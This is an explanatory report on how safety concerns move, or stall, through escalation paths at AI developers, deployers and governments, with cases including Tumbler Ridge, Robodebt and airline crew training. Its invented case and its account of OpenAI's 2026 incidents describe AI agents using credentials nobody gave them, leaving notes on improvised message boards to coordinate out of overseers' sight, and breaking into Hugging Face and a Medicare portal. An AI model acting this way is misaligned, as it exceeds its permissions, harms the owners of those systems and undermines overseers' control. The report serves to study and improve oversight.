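# Escalation paths in AI governance: what is needed when operators and committees do not act on safety concerns

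## What an escalation path is and the two ways it fails

An escalation path is the ordered set of people or bodies that a safety concern can reach, together with the rules for passing it from one to the next. Hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants and banks have such paths, and companies that build artificial intelligence have begun to write their own. They are needed because the people who see a problem first seldom have the authority to do much about it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a hypothetical government programme to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all mental work), states that the technical teams working directly with the models will know of a danger first, and that this knowledge then has to reach the project's leadership.

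The two kinds of organisation that matter most for AI are frontier developers and deployers. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these "frontier models" as the top tier of a class of systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and have many uses. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a government agency, that uses an AI system in its own work.

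In an invented case, an engineer at a frontier developer is reading the logs of a coding agent, an AI system that works through programming tasks by itself. The agent has permission to edit one code repository and run its tests. At 21:40 on a Tuesday, she sees that it has taken a password from a stray configuration file and used it to read another team's storage. She sends the log to the safety lead on call and asks whether to suspend the agent, but gets no reply. She could kill the process herself, but the job belongs to another team and no rule authorizes her to stop it. She goes home, and the agent runs all night.

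At ten the next morning, a launch committee meets to decide whether to publicly release the model behind the agent. A colleague the engineer had copied on her message has included it in the meeting papers. The members read it and discuss it for fifteen minutes. They conclude that whoever left the password unsecured was at fault and that customers will restrict the agent more tightly. They approve the release and record the decision in one line of the minutes.

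### The parts of a path

The engineer is a frontline operator, someone who runs, monitors or reviews a system directly and is likely to see a problem first. Her own judgement was the trigger that started the escalation path. A written rule, such as one requiring a report whenever the agent uses a password nobody gave it, could also have started the path and would have required less courage from her. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists "employee escalation" as one way of detecting a possible safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user feedback and notices from regulators or the press.

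The recipient was the safety lead, one person on duty at a known hour. This helps because nobody in particular is responsible for answering a message to a shared inbox. But her message carried no deadline and nobody had set one for his reply, so he was not late at 22:00 or even at 03:00. The path lacked a timeout, the period after which an unanswered concern passes automatically to the next recipient. OpenAI's framework describes procedures for judging how severe an incident is and notifying the right teams, and it mentions deadlines for reports to outside authorities, but it gives no time limit for an answer inside the company. The internal response plan that it summarises may contain one.

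A recipient also needs the power to act, in this case to suspend the agent, cancel the password or hold back the launch. The organisation needs a record of what the operator reported, who saw it, what they decided and why. Without that record, the committee on Wednesday morning cannot tell that the safety lead never replied.

The next step in an escalation path is where a concern goes when the response is missing or inadequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) outlines a sequence for embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Significant concerns would go to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, particularly serious or unresolved ones to an independent oversight body, and exceptional ones to a government body. The developer would keep the first chance to respond. According to the paper, the external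 steps may be hard to establish while such assessments remain voluntary.

Deadlines and next steps both depend on the default action, which is what happens to the system if nobody decides in time. The agent kept running because running was the default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the opposite default for advancing a model, which needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Under a rule like that, a launch waits if nobody decides, but the rule doesn't stop an agent that has already passed review.

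### Silence and acceptance

To the engineer, Tuesday night and Wednesday morning look much alike, because in both cases she had reported a danger and the work went on. But the escalation path failed in a different way each time, and a remedy for one failure would not have fixed the other.

Tuesday night was a non-response, which means that the responsible person either does not acknowledge a concern or acknowledges it but does not make a decision in time. An organisation can supply the missing decision without first working out whether the engineer was right, and the attraction is that it can do so automatically. A timeout passes her message to a deputy. If the deputy is asleep too, a cautious default suspends the agent until somebody wakes up.

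The committee's decision on Wednesday morning was a risk acceptance, a decision by an authorised person or committee to go ahead despite a known risk. Automatic escalation after a time limit would not have helped, because the committee answered promptly. Passing a concern upward every time someone dislikes the answer would not help either, because the decision would end up with whoever was most anxious. The committee may well have been right. It probably knew more than the engineer did about how customers set up the agent and what a delay would cost, while she knew more about what the agent had done that night. For decisions like this, the escalation path needs to specify who may reopen them and on what grounds.

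Some grounds are easy to state in advance. In its framework, OpenAI promises a written justification for each accepted risk, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' published policies, quotes a similar rule from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting its risks.

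The launch committee's decision, for example, rested on two premises, that the trouble came from a carelessly stored password and that customers would restrict the agent more tightly. If, a week later, another agent obtained a password that had been stored carefully, or a large customer turned out to have given the agent free access to its network, one of those premises would no longer hold. Anyone who could show this should be able to reopen the decision. But the minutes are a single line and don't record the premises, so an objector has nothing to test the decision against and can only say that she still disagrees.

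Sometimes she still disagrees, even on the same facts. This is the hardest situation, and formal dissent exists for it. A formal dissent is a written objection to a decision, and the organisation must review the objection and answer it. The review need not change anything, but somebody has to consider the objection and give reasons.

Real cases can be harder to classify. A committee that "notes" a report and moves to the next item has acknowledged it without deciding anything, so this is a non-response even if it appears in official minutes. The invented case is less obvious. The engineer had asked whether to suspend an agent that was running at that moment. The launch committee read her message and discussed it, but made a decision only about the release. At a quarter past ten on Wednesday nobody had answered her question, so a manager who now regards the matter as closed is mistaken.

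### Speaking, being answered and stopping

People who say that staff "can escalate" may mean that staff have a right to speak, a right to an answer, or the power to stop the work. An organisation can grant any one of these without the others.

The most common arrangement is the right to speak, which means that a person can raise a concern without retaliation. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's policy, which offers employees that protection and the option of anonymity. Confidential reporting and whistleblowing also belong here. In confidential reporting, a body knows who the reporter is but protects their identity, usually because it wants to learn from events. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger through a protected internal channel or to someone outside. Bommasani and colleagues class whistleblower protections, along with third-party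 evaluations and public information-sharing, as instruments of transparency. The label fits because these instruments bring information to people who lacked it, but they do not by themselves oblige anyone to reply.

A right to be answered requires the recipient to decide within a set time and give reasons. Developers' published promises offer part of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main policy on severe risks, commits the company to track and appropriately investigate reported breaches of the policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, let staff report possible non-compliance anonymously to a designated officer. Both promises concern breaches of the policy itself, so these channels are badly suited to dangers that break no written rule, and new technology produces many such dangers.

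Stop authority is the right to halt an activity at once without asking a superior first. It is the hardest of the three to locate in published documents. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) constructed a generic frontier developer from company policies, other public documents and legislation, then checked whether each safety control had a named person or body to exercise it. They found no one with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system's work. They also found that someone could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but no one had the power to narrow one. They caution that their developer is a composite and that real companies may have internal owners for these powers whom they do not disclose. Still, xAI's policy has a similar gap. xAI says "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant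 system" if it judges a catastrophe likely enough, but does not specify who would make that decision. NVIDIA is more specific, and gives separate risk-management teams the authority to intervene in development timelines and launch decisions.

The engineer had the right to speak and used it. With stop authority, she could have ended the agent's run at 21:45. A right to an answer would have got her a decision before morning, though quite possibly one she disliked. Neither would have changed what the committee did about the launch.

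### Who holds which role

Frontier developers usually have four layers of escalation. Staff report concerns. An advisory group of senior safety people weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate decides and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process and can reverse the decision. OpenAI's policy follows this pattern and lets the leadership decide without waiting for its advisers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy.

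Other developers assign the decision to different people, which affects where a concern can get stuck. Under the policies collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision on product safety to the chief scientist. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee decides, but a working group first chooses which issues the board will see. A concern could stop at that working group without anyone having accepted the risk. Amazon's evaluators report a crossed danger threshold to the company's chief security officer, its lawyers, and the senior vice-president for the team that develops the model, who presumably also has an interest in launching it.

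Outsiders often cannot tell who makes the final decision at an AI developer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and other high-risk industries. They found it unclear who had the final say or a veto over major decisions such as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and three others scored 25% for mentioning something similar. These scores rate written policies, and a company's practices may be better than its policy describes. But an employee deciding where to take an unanswered concern may have little else to go on.

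Roles at a deployer are more ordinary. In a hospital, the frontline operator might be a nurse who notices that a triage tool keeps ranking one kind of patient too low. Her concern would typically go to the manager responsible for the tool, then to a clinical safety or risk committee, then to the chief executive. Any of them may be able to take the tool out of use on their own wards, but they can't change the underlying model or easily find out whether other hospitals have the same problem. A deployer therefore needs a second path, leading to the developer, which may start at a low level in the developer's organization. OpenAI's list of detection channels includes support tickets and external reporting forms under end-user feedback, so a hospital's warning could start in the same queue as routine support requests.

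There is a general case against making escalation easy. Any system sensitive enough to catch rare dangers will also produce false alarms, which take up reviewers' attention. Under the monitoring arrangements that Carlucci and colleagues assume for their developer, people already have time to examine only a minority of cases in depth, so a large number of weak reports could cause them to miss the strong ones. Escalation can also cause delay. OpenAI says that its newer safety requirements slow the release of models, and a late release can hold back a security fix as easily as a hazard. People may also take less responsibility. If a dozen people can each halt a launch, each may assume that another has checked, and a manager who can pass a hard decision upward will sometimes do so to avoid making it. These objections apply most strongly to a stop power that anyone may use, for any reason and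 for as long as they like, and much less to a duty to answer. The safety lead could have read the log and written "leave it running" with a sentence of explanation within ten minutes.

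## Three cases in which concerns were not acted on in time

In the invented case, one concern was met first with silence and then with acceptance. Real organisations fail in both of these ways. A third failure is late notification, in which an organisation knows what has happened but takes too long to tell the people affected.

Two of the three cases involve OpenAI. The first is the company's decision in 2025 not to warn police about a ChatGPT user who later carried out a mass shooting. The second is its agents' break-ins to outside computer systems in the summer of 2026, including those of the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government website. The third is Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that raised false debts against hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI appears twice partly because lawsuits, a parliamentary inquiry and its own technical report have made its decisions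 unusually visible. Other developers have had similar problems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the reviewers had to determine whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether it warranted a referral to the police. They found that it broke the policies, and OpenAI banned the account.

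About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the user might commit real violence and urged senior management to contact the Canadian police. Management decided against it. OpenAI's rule required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral, and the company judged that the user's activity did not meet that standard.

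On 10 February 2026, about eight months later, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, six of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after it learned of the attack. When the user's name became public, the company discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

Most of this escalation path worked. Software caught the messages, people read them, and the employees who were worried could put their case to senior managers. The managers gave an answer, so a timeout would have made no difference. Their decision was a risk acceptance, although they may not have seen it that way, because they were applying a threshold and found that the case fell below it. A threshold can make an acceptance hard to recognise, because the file records only that the case did not qualify, even though someone has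 decided to live with whatever danger remains below the threshold.

The word "imminent" was also a poor fit for the evidence. A company that reads chat logs can tell that a person is preoccupied with violence, but it will seldom learn the date of an attack. O'Leary conceded much of this when she wrote in her letter that a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence even when there is a risk of it. The ban then made the problem worse, because OpenAI received no more messages through the closed account. It could have seen whether a credible threat was becoming imminent only by recognising the second account. The judgement that the threat was not yet imminent therefore became final, although nobody had decided that it should.

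OpenAI has since changed the rule. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, made its criteria more flexible, and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. She dated the work with the experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of it seems to have come before the shooting. She did not mention reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria. Such a review would have been a natural use of the power to reopen a decision, since an account that a dozen employees had argued over must have been among the closer decisions.

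OpenAI defends its high threshold on the grounds of privacy and the number of people it would otherwise report. O'Leary described referrals as "complex, challenging decisions" and noted that hundreds of millions of people use the company's products. Suppose that 300 million people use a chatbot and that one in 100,000 of them writes something equally alarming in a given year. That makes 3,000 people, almost none of whom will kill anyone. Some will be writing fiction, and others will be teenagers in distress. A visit from armed police could endanger those teenagers, and they might stop confiding in anyone if they expected one.

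British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, disputes the privacy argument. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports the province's claims that OpenAI already held the user's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public. If that is right, privacy did not prevent a referral, though the policy did not require one. The province's argument also does not address how a lower threshold would separate this user from thousands of harmless ones. An extra review by a specialist may do that better than a looser rule for calling the police.

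The parties to the lawsuits also dispute who made the decision. British Columbia alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders rejected the recommendation, citing a "higher threshold". Other plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, overruled recommendations to alert the police, according to Bond's (2026) NPR report, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people whose job includes protecting the company's image made the final decision on a question of public safety. Even if it is false, the employees who disagreed may have had no one else to take their concerns to after management said no.

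Altman publicly expressed regret in April 2026 that nobody had alerted the authorities. The courts have not yet settled who was responsible. In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in Northern California rejected most of OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) lists the company's three grounds: the Canadian police investigation, an American law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. Corley noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy. She allowed the parties to black out instructions for making weapons and, in one paragraph, a name. She set 8 December for the release of the otherwise unredacted complaints.

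According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the judge said the lawsuits also center on how ChatGPT itself responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. The logs should let outsiders assess what information the reviewers had in June 2025. They will not show what the managers said to one another, which matters more for working out where the escalation path failed.

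### OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for more than six weeks.

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents meant to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios, responders traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

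A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal software service, and on 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. The evaluations then resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling this incident were not aware of the message board or of how much the communication between agents mattered. By 8 July the agents had built another board and regained access to the internet, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

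The people who knew most about the agents' behaviour were not the people deciding whether to restart the tests. The team in May had seen agents breaking the terms of their confinement, and the responders in June had seen the board in use. But the leaders in July, who had the seniority to keep the evaluations switched off, thought they were dealing with an outage and some leaked credentials. If the team in May told nobody in charge, its concern never entered an escalation path. If it did tell somebody, that person failed to pass the concern on or act on it. Either way, a written trigger would have helped, such as a rule that any unauthorised internet access by an agent must be reported to a named person, who must clear it before the next test.

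The decision on 27 June was different because the staff on call did respond, but they accepted a risk. It was understandable that they were relaxed about odd behaviour, since a test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity by design. They needed a way to tell expected hacking from agents leaving the test. They were also a poor choice to accept a risk of this size. People on call usually have to decide quickly whether something is damaging the network now, and knowing that it isn't gives them little help in deciding whether a test should continue for another fortnight.

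An ordinary escalation path could have done little once the attack had begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that the agents did much of the damage within 13 hours. Escalation could have helped in May and June, when a person had time to read a log, ask a colleague and wait a day for an answer.

OpenAI was also slow to realise that the agents were its own. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among those affected. On 19 July one of its own security alerts led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigators had found. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that the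 two companies were investigating the same attack. It disclosed its role the next day. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the delay at roughly ten days, but nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI understood what had happened, because the warnings from May and June had not led anyone to suspect its own agents.

OpenAI, which later paused some of its training, accepts that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". This admission deserves some weight because it counts against the company, but outsiders have little to check it against. The research organisations METR and Redwood also examined the attack, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and June.

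The same summer, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI had given it the harmless task of researching medical spending. The agent gained access early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). The Australian government has found no indication that the agent reached anyone's personal information.

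Nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted the company to search its records of past training and testing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next steps from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach.

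The email arrived at 2:42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it that day. The cybersecurity team found it on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, during what the agency calls a "daily sweep". After the weekend, staff began to check whether the weakness was real, and on 15 September they confirmed it and reported it to the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had written "to just the public mailbox", as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026) reported.

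Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He thought staff had chosen the inbox because they treated the breach as a technical matter and so looked for technical counterparts instead of ministers (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

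Both explanations are plausible, and neither requires bad faith. Engineers report security flaws to such inboxes all the time, and a vague report can waste the recipient's time. OpenAI also had a lot to sort through, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. But an organisation that waits for the full facts often keeps the matter from the people best placed to establish them. Services Australia had the server and its logs, and confirmed the weakness in five days, including a weekend. It might have taken longer in August, without OpenAI's later findings, but it could have started four weeks earlier and stopped anyone else from exploiting the weakness while it investigated.

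OpenAI may also have had a faster route to the government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and a weak source, and the meeting does not show that Altman knew about the breach. If he did not, news of it had still not reached the head of OpenAI about three weeks after the security team recorded it.

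Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now notifies the affected party even when it does not fully understand the situation. The previous week, he said, it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI could drop this voluntary practice, and the Australian government has since moved to make notice compulsory. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that a government review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within set deadlines. It is still unclear how long those deadlines would be. They would not by themselves prevent a delay like the nine days the warning took to move up through the Australian government.

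### Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded money back from people who had received social security payments. It used simple arithmetic and involved no AI. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme took her annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as her income for every fortnight. A student might have earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then drawn benefits for six months while she had no work. Averaging would assign her an income of A$1,000 in each fortnight of unemployment and produce a debt she did not owe. She would then have to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips that were several years old.

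The Department of Human Services paid the benefits and proposed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and legislation. In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside Social Services advised that debts calculated in this way might not be consistent with the law. The social services minister, Scott Morrison, was briefed in early 2015 that the legislation might have to change. But the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was needed.

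A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, investigated how this had happened and reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, had known that the proposal was misleading and had stayed silent. Holmes did not accept that this was an oversight. She also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking the obvious question of why the legal problem had vanished. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

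The legal advice did not stop Robodebt because it never reached Cabinet, which made the decision without being told of the legal risk. The lawyers had answered the question put to them, correctly and in writing, but had no direct route to Cabinet. They relied on officials and a minister to pass the advice on, and those people wanted the savings that the scheme promised. Holmes was struck by how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal, and by how far public servants would go to oblige ministers who were looking for savings.

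After the department automated and expanded the scheme in 2016, frontline staff could see false debts in the files they handled. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, wrote directly to Campbell in 2017 to warn that the department was pursuing people for money they did not owe. She later told the commission that she had regarded this as stealing from them. Over the same period, the department improved its letters and online forms but kept averaging. Taylor could show that the results were wrong, but she did not have the 2014 advice, which would have let her argue that the whole method was unlawful. The staff who had that advice did not handle letters from the public.

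The department had other chances to stop. From 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal for social security appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging did not prove a debt. Human Services neither appealed against those rulings nor applied them to everyone else. Carney's rulings were unpublished, but an appeal would have taken the question to a level where decisions were public. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services another unfavourable opinion, in draft, and the department never asked for a final version. The people responsible for acting on a concern may all have read a draft, but because none of them has formally received it, none is obliged to respond.

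The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, after its solicitor-general advised that the practice was unlawful. The department's lawyers had first raised the problem almost five years earlier. In a 2021 judgment approving a settlement, the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion across about 433,000 people.

### Where each path broke

Most of these cases contain more than one failure, so the table lists the failures one by one.

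| Case and date | Who knew | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, June 2025 | Reviewers and senior managers at OpenAI | Managers decided not to tell the police | Risk acceptance |
| OpenAI's agents (Hugging Face), late May 2026 | An internal OpenAI team | The observation did not reach the leaders who needed it in July | Non-response, or no report at all |
| OpenAI's agents (Hugging Face), 27 June 2026 | Staff on call | They let the evaluation continue | Risk acceptance, by people too junior for it |
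| OpenAI's agents (Medicare), August to September 2026 | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI waited four weeks, then wrote to a public inbox | Late notification |
| OpenAI's agents (Medicare), September 2026 | Services Australia | The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office | Late notification inside government |
| Robodebt, 2014 to 2015 | Department lawyers, senior officials and a minister | Cabinet decided without hearing of the legal problem | Risk acceptance by people who concealed or overlooked the risk |
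| Robodebt, 2017 | Frontline staff and the head of the department | Objections did not change the method | Non-response |
| Robodebt, 2018 | Department of Social Services | Officials left adverse legal advice in draft | Non-response |

All of these cases are known because they ended badly, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many accounts its reviewers considered for referral in 2025, or how many users they were right not to refer. The same is true of the alerts that on-call staff dismissed in June 2026. If they dismissed a thousand and were wrong once, their judgement was good, and the fault lay in giving them such a consequential decision. A fair assessment depends on what the decision-makers could have known at the time and what the consequences would have been of acting on every case that looked the same.

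By that standard, the decision on Tumbler Ridge is the hardest to condemn, because the evidence was ambiguous and a mistaken call to the police could have done real harm to a teenager. Mistakenly stopping an evaluation on 27 June would have done much less harm, perhaps losing a few days of testing, so OpenAI needed less certainty to justify it. Hindsight matters even less in judging the Medicare delay, because OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had entered a government system, and that was enough to justify sending an email. The officials behind Robodebt can hardly use hindsight as an excuse, since their own lawyers had warned them before the first debt notice went out.

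## Getting a concern stated clearly enough to be heard

It is still unclear whether the OpenAI team that found the agents' message board in May 2026 told anyone senior about it. If it did not, that would not be unusual, since people who notice a danger often keep quiet or mention it so gently that the listener doesn't realise it was a warning. Psychologists have studied the reasons for decades, and airlines have spent more than forty years training crews to speak more plainly.

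### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, asked 40 employees whether they had ever felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and 85% said they had. The most common reason, which 30% gave, was fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and slightly fewer feared punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion. The sample is small, and a single occasion was enough to count, so we can't infer much from the 85% about how often people keep quiet. The reasons are more useful, because they suggest the limits of a rule against punishing staff who raise concerns. Such a rule could ease the fear of losing a job or a promotion, but it wouldn't stop colleagues from seeing someone as a troublemaker.

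*Debunking Four Myths About Employee Silence* (Detert, Burris and Harrison, 2010) found that employees kept quiet more often because speaking up seemed futile than because they were afraid. In the national survey it drew on, run by Cornell University, about 25% of respondents had kept quiet about routine problems to avoid wasting their time, and about 20% had held back suggestions because they feared the consequences. Forty-two percent spoke up on some occasions but held back when they had nothing to gain or something to lose, so a manager whose staff bring her problems every week may still not hear about all of them. Each unanswered report also makes the next one less likely, because it gives the employee reason to think that reporting is futile.

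Deference to rank can keep people quiet even when a written rule supports them. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, Hofling and colleagues (1966) had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses, claim to be a doctor, and order twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. The nurses did not know him, and hospital policy forbade telephone orders. All but one set off to give the drug before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson (1977) ran a similar experiment with a familiar drug and let the nurses talk to colleagues first. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Deference seems to be strongest in people who are alone and unsure of the facts, roughly the position of an engineer reading another team's logs at night.

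People can also be less likely to speak up when more people are around, because each may assume that somebody else has reported the problem. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms, connected them by intercom, and played a recording of another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85% sought help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) found the same tendency in a company and in experiments, and called it *The Voice Bystander Effect*. Employees were less likely to raise a problem with a manager if they thought their co-workers knew about it too. An odd log entry posted in a chat channel with sixty members may therefore go unreported.

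Staff at organizations that deploy AI have begun to describe similar pressures. IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* (2026) covers a survey by GoTo, an IT software company, in which 31% of employees felt an "unspoken pressure" to keep quiet about AI-related mistakes. Another 14% said they had reported an AI error to a leader who told them to keep it quiet, which gave them a reason not to report the next one.

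### The survey of AI workers

In October 2026, a much higher figure for the AI industry began to circulate. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety in internal meetings. The figure comes from a survey that Movchan Agency ran and published on its own blog. As reasons for silence, 42% of respondents cited fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40% cited fear of losing equity, the company shares that staff typically earn by staying for several years.

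The headline is broader than the survey question. According to Mousicos, respondents said they had stayed quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. That would include an engineer who let a colleague's inflated benchmark score pass, as well as one who kept quiet about a suspicion that a model could help someone build a weapon. The 82% includes people who had done this only once, so the 54% who had done it more than once is a better guide to habit.

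How well the survey represents AI workers in general depends on how many people answered and how Movchan Agency found them. A link shared among people already worried about AI would produce a high figure. A paid panel that let anyone claim to work in AI would measure a different group, perhaps mostly people at companies that have bought a chatbot. Of the respondents, 72% said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capabilities, which could mean that either the sample or the workforce leans towards the worried. Until a skewed sample is ruled out, 82% is not a reliable estimate of the share of AI workers who keep quiet, and it is even less reliable for workers at frontier developers.

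AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has designed its own survey on barriers to speaking up, with stronger checks on who is answering. It recruits through routes that give a first indication of a respondent's identity and employer, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and checks the results for contradictions. These checks would remove impostors, but the sample would still not be representative because people with a grievance are more likely to volunteer.

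Milliken and her colleagues got 85% when they asked people in ordinary jobs a similar question, so the 82%, even if accurate, doesn't show that AI companies are unusually bad. Equity may set AI companies apart, since a worker with unvested shares can lose far more by annoying an employer than most people can.

### How airlines taught crews to challenge

The same problem occurred in aviation, in a case where a voice recorder captured the conversation. On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off in fog at Tenerife while a Pan Am 747 was still on the runway. The collision killed 583 people. The KLM captain was one of the airline's most senior instructors. When he first pushed the throttles forward, his first officer pointed out that they had no air traffic control clearance, and he stopped. The controller then gave them a route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off,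 and the captain started again. This time the first officer did not object. The flight engineer, who had overheard the Pan Am crew on the radio, asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said emphatically that it was, and nobody asked again.

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 suspected a fault in the landing gear as they approached Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while they dealt with the gear and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. His first officer and flight engineer both mentioned the fuel. When the captain proposed to keep circling for another fifteen minutes, the engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here", but did not say that the engines would stop. The engines stopped, and the aircraft crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

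The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) put most of the blame on the captain. But it also faulted the other two crew members for either not fully grasping how serious the fuel shortage was or not getting their concern across to him. It recommended that airlines teach junior crew to be assertive and captains to invite their opinions. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United started the first comprehensive course in 1981. The training, which became known as crew resource management (CRM), teaches junior members to speak clearly and captains to listen, so that the crew can use everyone's knowledge.

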